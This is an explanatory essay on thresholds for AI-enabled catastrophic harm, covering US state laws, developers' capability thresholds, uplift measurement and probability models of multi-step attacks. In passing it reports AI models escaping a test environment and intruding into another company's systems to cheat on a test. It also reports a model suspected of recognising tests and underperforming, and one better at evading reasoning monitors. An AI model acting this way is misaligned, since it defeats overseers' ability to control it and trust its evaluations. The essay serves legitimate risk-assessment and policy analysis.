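# Capability thresholds for AI-enabled catastrophic harm and the role of human operators

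## What has to come together for an AI system to cause a catastrophe

AI-enabled catastrophic harm is death, injury or damage on a very large scale to which an artificial intelligence system materially contributed. The main concerns are biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, and AI systems that escape their owners' control. Capability is only one ingredient of such harm, although much of the public debate focuses on it. A system of modest ability might do great damage if somebody connected it to dangerous machinery and told it to go ahead. The protection provided by the limits of present systems therefore depends partly on what the people around them supply, such as access and instructions.

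A *model* is the trained program, a very large file of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser, an email account, a terminal for running programs, or a robot arm. The model outputs a command, ordinary software executes it, and the result becomes the model's next input. This repeats until the task is finished or somebody stops the loop. The *operator* is the person or group that starts the system, gives it goals and tools, and can stop it.

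The same model can therefore advise a person or act through tools. Advice has an effect only if a person acts on it, and that person may misread it, lose their nerve or get caught. When an agent issues a command to delete a database, the database is deleted without a person having to carry out the step.

### Five conditions

An AI system can cause a catastrophe only if five conditions hold at once. Someone or something has to aim at the harm, or at a goal that would cause it. The system has to accept the task, which it may not do, because developers train models to refuse many dangerous requests and filter what users type. It needs access to the accounts, credentials, machines, materials or controls through which it can affect the world. It has to complete every step that people don't do for it. Finally, the harm has to occur before anyone interrupts the system.

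Whether people can stop a harm in time depends on how quickly it unfolds. In November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that companies be required to have verified procedures for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Such a power would help against a harm that unfolds over days but would do little about one that is over before anyone can order a shutdown. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, lists speed and irreversibility among the features of risks that need special treatment.

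Probability theory gives a compact way to write all this down:

P(harm) = P(aim) × P(acceptance) × P(access) × P(completion) × P(no interruption)

Each term is the chance that its condition holds, given that the earlier conditions hold. If any term is close to zero, the product is too, so one firm barrier can be enough to make a catastrophe unlikely. But the terms depend on one another, as a hypothetical example shows.

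A mill pond on a hill, for example, might have a motorised sluice gate and a campsite in the valley below. The mill's owner has installed a cheap voice assistant for switching lights on and off, and an electrician has connected the gate motor to the same control box. The assistant cannot plan, has no information about water and would do badly on any test of general ability. It only has to recognise the word "open". A spiteful guest could flood the campsite with one command, and so could one misheard sentence at night. In the second case nobody intended a flood, and the only "aim" was the assistant's task of opening a gate. Nearly everything the flood required was in place months earlier, when the electrician wired the gate without meaning any harm.

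If the assistant were replaced by a laptop running the most capable model in the world, with no connection to anything, the model could calculate the flood to the centimetre but could not lift the gate. Somebody would have to walk up the hill and turn the wheel, and that person might well question the request.

If the laptop also had an email account, the model could use its skill to gain access to the gate's controls. It could write to the owner posing as an insurance inspector, or find the password for the control box in an old message. A strong system can therefore start with less access than a weak one, which needs people to give it access. But neither would flood anyone if the gate took six hours to rise and a warden walked past every hour, because the warden would notice in time to stop it.

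So the claim that a system "isn't capable enough" concerns the completion term, and only for a particular list of steps. Shortening that list, for instance by wiring the switch to the system, weakens the claim even if the model hasn't improved.

### Three routes

People and machines can divide these conditions between them in different ways, and three divisions matter most.

A person may use AI as an adviser. The person has the aim and the access and does the physical work, while the model provides knowledge, plans and help when something goes wrong.

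An operator may instead direct an AI agent to cause the harm. The operator still supplies the aim, and perhaps resources such as a stolen password or a rented server, but the agent carries out some or all of the steps. It then matters how many steps the operator still has to do and how often they have to step in when the agent fails.

An agent may also do harm nobody asked for. The operator gives it access and a goal that looks innocent, but the agent pursues that goal in a harmful way. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Carter Musheno, CSIS, 2026) discusses a case from July 2026. During an internal test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models found a way out of the isolated test environment and broke into systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, for information that helped them cheat on the test. People had set the test and its objective, but nobody had ordered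 the intrusion. Refusing harmful requests gives little protection in a case like this, because the operator never makes one.

Musheno rightly distinguishes danger from disobedience, which are easy to confuse. A *misaligned* model is one that does not behave as its developers and users intend. A model that obediently helps a murderer is dangerous even though it is not misaligned in this sense. A misaligned model may also pose no danger if it has no access to anything.

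Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) classify these risks differently in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which reports a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. They put all deliberate human use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks in one category, whether the AI advises or acts. A second category covers dangerous capabilities themselves, which might cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. They acknowledge that the two overlap, and that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

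### How large a harm counts as a catastrophe

The lowest threshold in wide use comes from American state law. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property losses, from a single incident.

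The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same figures and does not count a fall in the value of shares as damage. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

Both states initially proposed higher thresholds. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists more than 100 people in an earlier draft of SB 53, and the New York State Senate's original bill text used 100 or more. New York legislators lowered the number when they rewrote the act to resemble California's, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

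Size alone does not make an incident count under either law. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
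- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This list only loosely matches the three routes. On a plain reading, it excludes a criminal who asks a model how to break into a company's network and then carries out the attack himself, because the clause on assistance covers only weapons and the clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct without "meaningful" human oversight. It may also exclude an operator who watches an agent through an attack and corrects its mistakes, depending on how a court interprets "meaningful."

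Saeri and colleagues set a far higher threshold. Their experts assigned probabilities to five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", meant for example more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. That is 20,000 times the legal threshold for deaths and 100 times the one for financial loss. An incident that kills 60 people could be a catastrophe under the California law, but the survey classed harm with 1 to 99 casualties as "substantial", its middle level. Britain's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, falls between the two, at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage.

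Whether a limited AI system could cause a catastrophe depends on how catastrophe is defined. A disaster involving a single building, train or failed machine can cause more than 50 casualties, and a system with the right access might need only a few steps to cause that many. Very few things can kill a million people. A pandemic requires something that spreads by itself, and a nuclear war requires weapons that only states possess. An AI system with a good internet connection has neither. A person can therefore consistently believe that today's systems could cause a catastrophe as SB 53 defines it and that they are nowhere near causing one as the survey defines it.

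Probability estimates also depend on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues compare their survey results with forecasting tournaments, one of which set the threshold at 800 million deaths, and the tournaments' probabilities were much lower. The threshold probably explains only part of that gap, since the survey asked specialists in AI risk, who tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do.

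The legal definitions pair a threshold of $1 billion with one of 50 casualties, or $20 million per casualty. The survey's thresholds work out at $100,000 per death, so its financial threshold is much easier to reach than its death threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not match across kinds of harm. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. This suggests that losses from many small frauds could add up to a catastrophe in the survey, which they could not do under SB 53's single-incident rule. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* summarised the survey as being about mass harm "that could kill millions", but some of the probability in the survey's estimates may belong to outcomes in which nobody dies.

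### Uplift

A person who uses AI as an adviser might have been able to find the same information elsewhere. *Uplift* is therefore defined as how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with the tools they already had. To measure it, testers give two groups of similar people the same task, let one group use the model and the internet and the other only the internet, and compare their results.

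Without the comparison group, a test mostly measures the danger of information that people can already get elsewhere. A model that can recite a chemistry textbook will do well in an exam on poisons, but someone who already owns the textbook gains nothing from the model. Both state laws likewise exclude information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model of the kind behind chatbots).

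The baseline has to include more than a search engine. Musheno compares everything an actor can draw on, including training, money, materials, equipment and colleagues, to a ladder, and the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for that actor to a gate. AI can add only missing rungs, and not all of them. It may explain how to enrich uranium without supplying a centrifuge, or write propaganda without supplying an audience that trusts the author. A novice might need thirty more rungs to reach the gate, compared with one for a biologist who has a laboratory and experienced colleagues.

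The risk a model adds depends heavily on who uses it, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing some dangerous task from 1% to 5%, and an expert's from 60% to 70%. The novice's chance grows fivefold and the expert's by a sixth, but the expert gains more percentage points. Which increase is worse depends on how many novices and experts would try. If 1,000 novices and 10 experts try, the model produces about 40 extra successes among the novices and one among the experts. If no novices want to try, it produces no extra successes among them.

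Another question is whether the baseline should include earlier AI models. A developer can fairly argue that a new model adds little risk if a rival already sells one nearly as good. But if every developer argues this way, each release looks harmless compared with the last while the total risk keeps rising, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". A baseline fixed at some past date avoids this, but it holds back a careful developer while careless ones carry on. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are closer to a fixed baseline, perhaps unintentionally, because their exemption covers only sources *other than* a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot invoke it by pointing to a competitor's chatbot.

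Uplift, the difference a model makes to what an attacker can do, is the best measure when the AI acts as an adviser. For an agent that acts on orders, CSIS usefully suggests also asking how many fewer people the work requires. An operator who gets no better at hacking may still use the agent to do in an afternoon what used to take a team. When an agent does harm that nobody ordered, there is no would-be attacker to test with and without the model, so an assessment has to start from what the agent can access and how it behaves when its task gets difficult.

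## How developers and laws define the point at which a model becomes too dangerous

Nobody can measure the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe directly. A developer can instead describe in advance what a dangerously capable model could do, test each new model against that description, and promise stronger protection for any model that fits it. Such a description is called a *capability threshold*. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve companies. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, most often for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

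### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. A *risk threshold* is a limit on expected harm, such as deaths or dollars lost per year. For the voice assistant wired to the sluice gate, a capability threshold might be "can open the gate on command", and a risk threshold might be a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of flooding the campsite. When the campsite closes for the winter, the risk almost vanishes, but the assistant is still over the capability threshold because it can still open the gate. If a hundred other mills install the same assistant, each above a campsite, the total risk multiplies while the assistant's capability stays the same.

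Capability thresholds are attractive because a company can test for them in a laboratory. Risk is harder to measure because it depends on how many people would attempt an attack, what they already have and how well their victims defend themselves, and nobody knows these things well. In a 2024 paper on risk thresholds, Koessler and colleagues therefore proposed using both risk and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much expected harm is tolerable, then model how the harm could come about and use the result to set a capability threshold. In practice, companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

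### The wording of the thresholds

The table below compares the main thresholds of four developers. OpenAI's thresholds come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind's come from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of a document formerly called the Frontier AI Framework.

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known kinds of weapon and CB-2 concerns novel ones. The table's description of CB-2 follows MCNAIR, which published an outside review of one of Anthropic's rulings. For CB-1, the baseline and the people involved follow CBRN-3, the corresponding level in Anthropic's earlier policy. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

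In the cyber rows, a *zero-day exploit* is a working attack on a software flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and a *hardened* target is a well-defended one.

| Threshold | What the model could do | What it measures | Compared with | People involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables someone to create a known threat | Uplift | Tools available in 2021 | A novice with a basic relevant technical background |
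| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable the development of a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle when connected to equipment | Uplift or ability | No stated baseline | An expert, or nobody |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Ability | No stated baseline | Unspecified |
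| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Develop zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened critical systems, or devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish | Ability | No stated baseline | Nobody, or only someone to set a high-level goal |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Uplift and expected harm | A world without generative AI | Unspecified |
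| Google DeepMind, CBRN level 1 | Help with CBRN weapons enough to add expected harm at severe scale | Uplift and expected harm | A world without generative AI | Actors with low to medium resources |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Help significantly with known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Uplift | No stated baseline | People with basic technical backgrounds |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Replace the highly specialised expertise that a novel chemical or biological weapon requires | Uplift | Expert researchers | A well-resourced team |
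| Meta, version 2 | "Substantially contribute" to a scenario that could end in catastrophe | Uplift | No stated baseline | Low- and high-skill actors, including states |

OpenAI compares what a novice could do with a model to what the same novice could have done with the tools of 2021, while Google uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Both baselines are fixed, which guards against risk creep, where each new model adds only a little risk over the last but the total keeps growing.

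OpenAI's cyber levels have no baseline, so a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's, as Anterola and colleagues point out. This might happen if the model could automate an attack that criminals already carry out cheaply by other means, because it would have the ability but add little harm.

The condition "without human intervention" is hard to meet, and it has little to do with how much damage an attack does. Suppose a model carries out 38 of the 40 steps of an attack on a power company, and a skilled operator does the other two in an afternoon. Because a person intervened, the attack doesn't show that the model meets the first of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical, even though it would affect the company's customers just as much as a fully automated attack. The model would probably still qualify as High, which brings weaker obligations.

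One way a model can reach the Critical threshold in biology is by completing the whole cycle of making a biological agent when somebody connects it to suitable tools and equipment. Whether a model has crossed the threshold therefore depends partly on what laboratory machinery exists, so an old model could cross it when a robotics company releases a better machine.

### What happens when a model crosses a threshold

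According to the text METR reproduces, OpenAI defines its High threshold as a significant increase in existing routes to severe harm, and its Critical threshold as a meaningful risk of a new kind of route "with no ready precedent". A model at High must have security controls during development and safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before release. Critical does not forbid release, but it also requires safeguards against the risk during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. That makes sense because even an unreleased model could be stolen or do damage from inside the company.

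At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk first assign a model a level based on the model without added protections. The level determines which measures the company must take, and staff then assess the remaining risk. The framework allows Meta to develop or deploy a model that would substantially contribute to a threat scenario once the company has defined, implemented and validated the safeguards. Some policies go further, at least in writing. Of the twelve policies, METR counted nine that set conditions for halting deployment and eight that set conditions for halting development.

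Applying a threshold requires someone to decide whether a model has crossed it. Tests can show that a model has an ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one, because a model may fail only because the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. A cautious developer therefore acts as soon as it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and it designated the model Critical on 1 September.

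The "cannot rule out" rule puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe, but a developer has to be willing to apply it to close calls. In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic acknowledged that this judgement was much less clear than for previous models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On a strict reading of "cannot rule out", that much uncertainty might well mean that Mythos 5 counts as having crossed CB-2.

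### What the law adds

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic harm but lets companies set their own thresholds for the capabilities that could lead to it. Large frontier developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. According to the clause METR reproduces, the framework must describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the thresholds may have several tiers. New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach.

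Laws that require companies to follow their own published safety policies turn voluntary promises into legal duties. But a cautious lawyer would probably advise a company to keep its policy vague, because a company that promises little has little to comply with, while one that sets a strict threshold and misses it may be in breach.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which applies to companies that sign it, sets more detailed requirements for the form of a threshold but also leaves the content to the companies. For each systemic risk, signatories must define measurable tiers in terms of model capabilities, and they may add other measures such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached.

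On a plain reading of the European code, this last requirement means OpenAI needs to define another cyber tier somewhere, because its scale has nothing above Critical. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suggests that there should perhaps be a higher level to test for now that OpenAI's models have reached the top one. A higher level would also be useful in practice, because without it the next large jump in ability won't change the rating. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the code, but it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

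### Where the newest models stand

OpenAI's cyber ratings rose quickly in 2026. In February, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first of its models to be rated High. OpenAI later gave the GPT-5.6 models the same rating because they could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but had been unable to carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. It then rated GPT-6 Astra Critical. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's testing and safety, is dated 3 September.

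OpenAI released its newest pair of models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November together with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Both models are rated Critical in cyber and High in biology and chemistry. Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches High in self-improvement, the capacity to help make AI systems better, as Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported. Sol does not reach that level. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that Astra broke into the hardest simulated network of Britain's AI Security Institute in all 12 attempts, so the cyber rating does not seem overcautious.

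The biological rating is less settled. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment, describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in ability. According to system card passages quoted by thezvi, OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that crosses the Critical threshold in biology and is developing four representative scenarios for that purpose. Thezvi doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra is already Critical but isn't sure, because he suspects that it recognised some of the tests and did worse on them than it could have. OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. This doesn't establish that the model underperformed deliberately, but it makes any rating based on a low score less reliable.

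Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms. According to its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. MCNAIR's review notes that most of the public evidence for this conclusion came from tests that require a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had introduced its most recent automated test for CB-2, on designing RNA sequences, in May with an earlier model.

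A developer can also place a model by comparing it with one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, starts from the finding that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic had already assessed. This saves work, but it is possible only for models behind the leader. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which is not behind. thezvi reports that it was about level with GPT-6.2 Astra on the general capabilities index of Epoch, a research organisation. The September ruling on Mythos 5.1 therefore can't settle where Anthropic's newest models stand.

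Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so its models have no cyber ratings comparable to those OpenAI gives its own. This difference in labels doesn't show that OpenAI's models are more dangerous for hacking than Anthropic's.

### A common minimum

A July 2026 paper by Anterola and colleagues compares how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic word their cyber thresholds, with the aim of reconciling them. It concludes that OpenAI's High level and Google's single level describe roughly the same harm, large-scale attacks on defended targets, so a shared minimum is feasible there. OpenAI's Critical level has no equivalent at Google or Anthropic to harmonise it with.

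To turn the different wordings into one unit, they estimate expected harm. For one type of attack the formula is

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm of a success. The harm AI adds is the figure with AI minus the figure without it, summed over all types of attack.

Suppose extortionists attack 10,000 companies a year, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each successful attack costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If AI raises the number of attacks to 15,000 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $450 million, so AI has added $250 million.

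Another multiplier reflects how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's own service has a multiplier of 1, and access limited to approved customers has a lower one. Publishing the model's files can raise the multiplier above 1, because people can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety layers. If approved access had a multiplier of 0.2, the added harm in the example would fall from $250 million to $50 million, even though the model would be just as capable.

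The arithmetic is sound, but its inputs are uncertain. Anterola and colleagues describe their attack volumes, success probabilities and release multipliers as illustrative values they chose themselves, and they consider the evidence on release conditions the weakest. This matters because a company deciding whether to release a model to approved customers or to the general public needs a reliable release multiplier.

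For cyber, Anterola and colleagues look for a minimum amount of added annual harm, using the $1 billion in SB 53 as a benchmark. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the central figure, a model would add $1 billion by making the world's cybercriminals 0.2% more damaging, and it is very likely that some model already has. The same $1 billion is 6% of the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024. SB 53 itself counts only property losses from a single incident, which is a much harder condition to meet than a worldwide annual total. Anterola and colleagues warn that these quantities are not directly comparable, and that warning is more important than any particular number their model produces.

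In biology, they found too little evidence to support a numerical minimum. For automated AI research, they abandoned modelling harm in favour of a procedure that measures the rate of AI progress, establishes the past trend and checks whether a new model breaks it. They consider this threshold the easiest of the three to agree on because it already covers the language all three companies use.

### Whether companies loosen thresholds as models approach them

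A threshold offers no protection if a company moves it whenever a model gets near it. Critics have accused the leading companies of doing this, and they are right in some cases but not in others.

It fits Anthropic's cyber category best. Version 2.2 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy named the automation of sophisticated destructive cyberattacks as a capability that could pose serious risks, but left open where the threshold should be and which safeguards it should trigger. Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped the category without settling either question. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber abilities, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, and Fable 5.1 comes with cyber safeguards, but dropping the category removed the prospect of a written commitment that outsiders could hold the company to.

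Anthropic generally treats safety as "a collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on what several developers do. That is a fair reason for a company to hesitate before accepting limits that others haven't, but it doesn't explain why cyber should have no threshold when chemical and biological weapons have two.

OpenAI narrowed its framework in April 2025, when it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for minimising them. The revision can be both narrower and more focused. But version 3.0 of Google's framework, published five months later, covers harmful manipulation, so a safety framework can probably address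 the subject.

The same revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk did not increase, according to The Decoder. This condition is a real constraint if OpenAI applies it honestly, but it is hard for outsiders to check because nobody can measure overall risk.

In February 2026, safety experts and OpenAI disagreed about which safeguards were required once a model reached a threshold. When GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold for cyber risk, the experts claimed that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. Fortune (2026)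 returned to the question in July, after the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's models reportedly operated independently for days. This seems to meet the autonomy condition, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong in February, because the intrusion involved other models and happened five months later.

In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, following the Hugging Face breach and its finding that Astra may have reached the critical level, the top of the framework's scale, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that at the same time the company paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold and made closer monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which uses roughly 20%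 more computing. These measures suggest that OpenAI was not loosening its rules to accommodate Astra, although the timing of the rewrite looks bad.

OpenAI did not soften its definition of Critical cyber capability as Astra approached it. The two conditions it applied on 1 September 2026 are in substance those it published in April 2025, and it found that Astra, its own flagship, met the threshold. OpenAI could have quietly reworded either condition to avoid the label.

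Commercial practice may loosen even if the wording of the thresholds does not change. In November, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 on general sale two weeks after restricting a model with comparable cyber capabilities to vetted security teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*. The public version has stricter default limits on risky cyber requests, which OpenAI admits hinder some legitimate research. OpenAI planned to give a version that refuses less only to a small, separately approved group. Whether the general release amounts to loosening depends on how well the default limits hold.

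Meta's revision made its framework stricter in some ways and looser in another. Meta replaced its original test, whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, with whether the model would substantially contribute to one. The new test is much easier to meet. A model that supplies a third of what an attacker needs might contribute substantially even if a textbook could have supplied the same third. Meta also added loss of control to the risks it covers. However, in the first version Meta promised to "stop development" of a model at the critical level if it could not mitigate the risk. The corresponding sentence in the second version omits those words and refers only to a table of measures.

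OpenAI has since proposed that companies agree on thresholds. On 30 November 2026 it called on leading developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new level of capability, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Developers would first have to prove that people can monitor the system's behaviour well enough. OpenAI might find this difficult to prove for its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which in some tests was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

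## Why long harmful plans fail, and how people and retries change the odds

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber depends on whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish without human intervention. This is hard because every step is another chance to fail. If a single failed step is enough to end the attack, a model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will still usually fail at a long one.

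### Plans in which every step must succeed

Suppose a plan has n steps and fails if any one of them fails. The chance of finishing it is

P(completion) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where p₁ is the chance of completing the first step, p₂ is the chance of completing the second once the first is done, and so on. Anterola and colleagues use this product for both cyber and biological attacks. It follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it is exact as long as each number takes the earlier steps into account.

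If each of a plan's n steps has the same chance p of success, multiplying them gives a pⁿ chance of completing the plan. One simulated attack on a corporate network, used to evaluate AI agents, has 32 steps. An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps would complete a plan of that length about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is about 19%, and at 99% it is about 72%. The improvement from 95% to 99% would look modest in a test of single steps, but it nearly quadruples the chance of completing the whole plan. Long plans can therefore go from very unlikely to likely to succeed without a dramatic improvement at each step.

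A step counts as failed only if the agent never completes it. An agent that succeeds at a step 70% of the time has a 91% chance of completing it if it can retry once without being noticed and the two attempts are independent. Software often reports errors immediately, so an agent can correct many mistakes before they ruin the plan.

Some steps also have several possible routes, and any one of them will do. The chance of completing such a step is

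P(step) = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)…

where a, b and c are the chances of the separate routes. Three routes with a 30% chance each give the step a 66% chance. An intruder, for instance, might get into a network either by deceiving an employee or through a software flaw. Anterola and colleagues point out that a calculation with only one route for such a stage understates the attacker's chances.

### What a person adds

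Suppose an AI agent has a 99% chance of success on each of 30 of the 32 steps and a 30% chance on each of the other two. Its chance of finishing alone is 0.99³⁰ × 0.3², or about 7%. If an operator does the two weak steps with a 90% chance of success on each, the overall chance is nine times as high, or about 60%.

A better model might not have helped as much. If a new version succeeded at each of the thirty easy steps 99.9% of the time but was no better at the two hard ones, its chance of completing the attack alone would be about 9%. So the share of an attack that a model can automate is a poor guide to how close it is to doing the whole attack. Which steps are left, and whether somebody is available to do them, matter much more.

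Anterola and colleagues use numbers that draw on expert estimates to model a mid-level criminal attack on a company as a chain of phases, which gives a success chance of about 8.4%. When they vary the success chances of only two phases, moving through the victim's network (from 50% to 80%) and getting data out (from 70% to 95%), the total ranges from about 5% to about 12%. They borrowed the phase values from a ransomware scenario and regard the result as a placeholder, so the range illustrates the model's structure and is not a forecast.

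The same calculation works with the roles reversed. Suppose a person has a 99% chance of completing each of 29 steps in a plan, but only a 25% chance on each of the other three because they lack the knowledge. Alone, they have about a 1% chance of finishing. If a model's advice raises each of the three weak steps to 75%, the chance of finishing rises to about 32%, and that increase is the model's uplift.

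But if one of the three steps depends on hands-on skill and the model can help only with the other two, the chance reaches only about 11%. Even if better advice from the model meant those two steps never failed, the chance would be only about 19%. Physical steps can therefore limit uplift even when the model's knowledge is excellent.

These examples assume that separately measured success rates can be multiplied, but in practice steps tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose half of all attackers complete each step 99% of the time and the other half 91%. The average success rate on the first step is 95%, which would suggest a 19% chance of finishing 32 steps. The true average is about 39%, because the skilled half finish 72% of the time and the others 5%. Anterola and colleagues account for this in their biological model by estimating each chance separately for each class of attacker. Their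 cyber model doesn't do this, and it leaves out correlation between stages.

Correlation can also work against the attacker. An agent that misunderstands its goal at step 3 may carry out the next twenty steps flawlessly but toward the wrong goal. A person who occasionally checks the work might catch the mistake, a contribution that counting steps would not measure.

### Retries and detection

An attacker who fails may be able to start again. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and let d be the chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign, because someone notices, the police arrive, or the money runs out. The attacker succeeds on the first attempt with chance p. To succeed on the second, they must fail, survive the failure and then succeed, which has chance (1 − p)(1 − d)p. Adding up all the later attempts in the same way gives

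P(eventual success) = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (p) and each failure has a 50% chance of ending the campaign (d), the attacker eventually succeeds about 10% of the time. Lowering d to 5% raises this to about 51%, even though the attacker is no more skilled.

If p rises from 5% to 20% while d stays at 50%, this attacker's chance of eventual success rises to 33%. That fourfold increase in skill helps less than a tenfold drop in the chance of getting caught would. Detection is therefore very valuable to defenders, even when it doesn't prevent the individual attempt.

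Cyberattacks usually tolerate failure better than physical attacks. A failed login or a crashed exploit barely sets the attacker back and may leave only a log entry that nobody reads. The attacker can try again from another account or target a thousand other companies at the same time. A failed physical attack may use up material that took months to obtain, injure the attacker, or leave evidence at a scene the attacker still has to escape.

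This pattern has exceptions in both directions. A well-defended network may lock out an intruder after one mistake, and an attacker who uses a secret software flaw clumsily may reveal it to the people who can fix it. Conversely, somebody practising a laboratory technique in private can fail for months unnoticed. The value of d at each stage is what matters, and it depends on the defenders as much as on the field.

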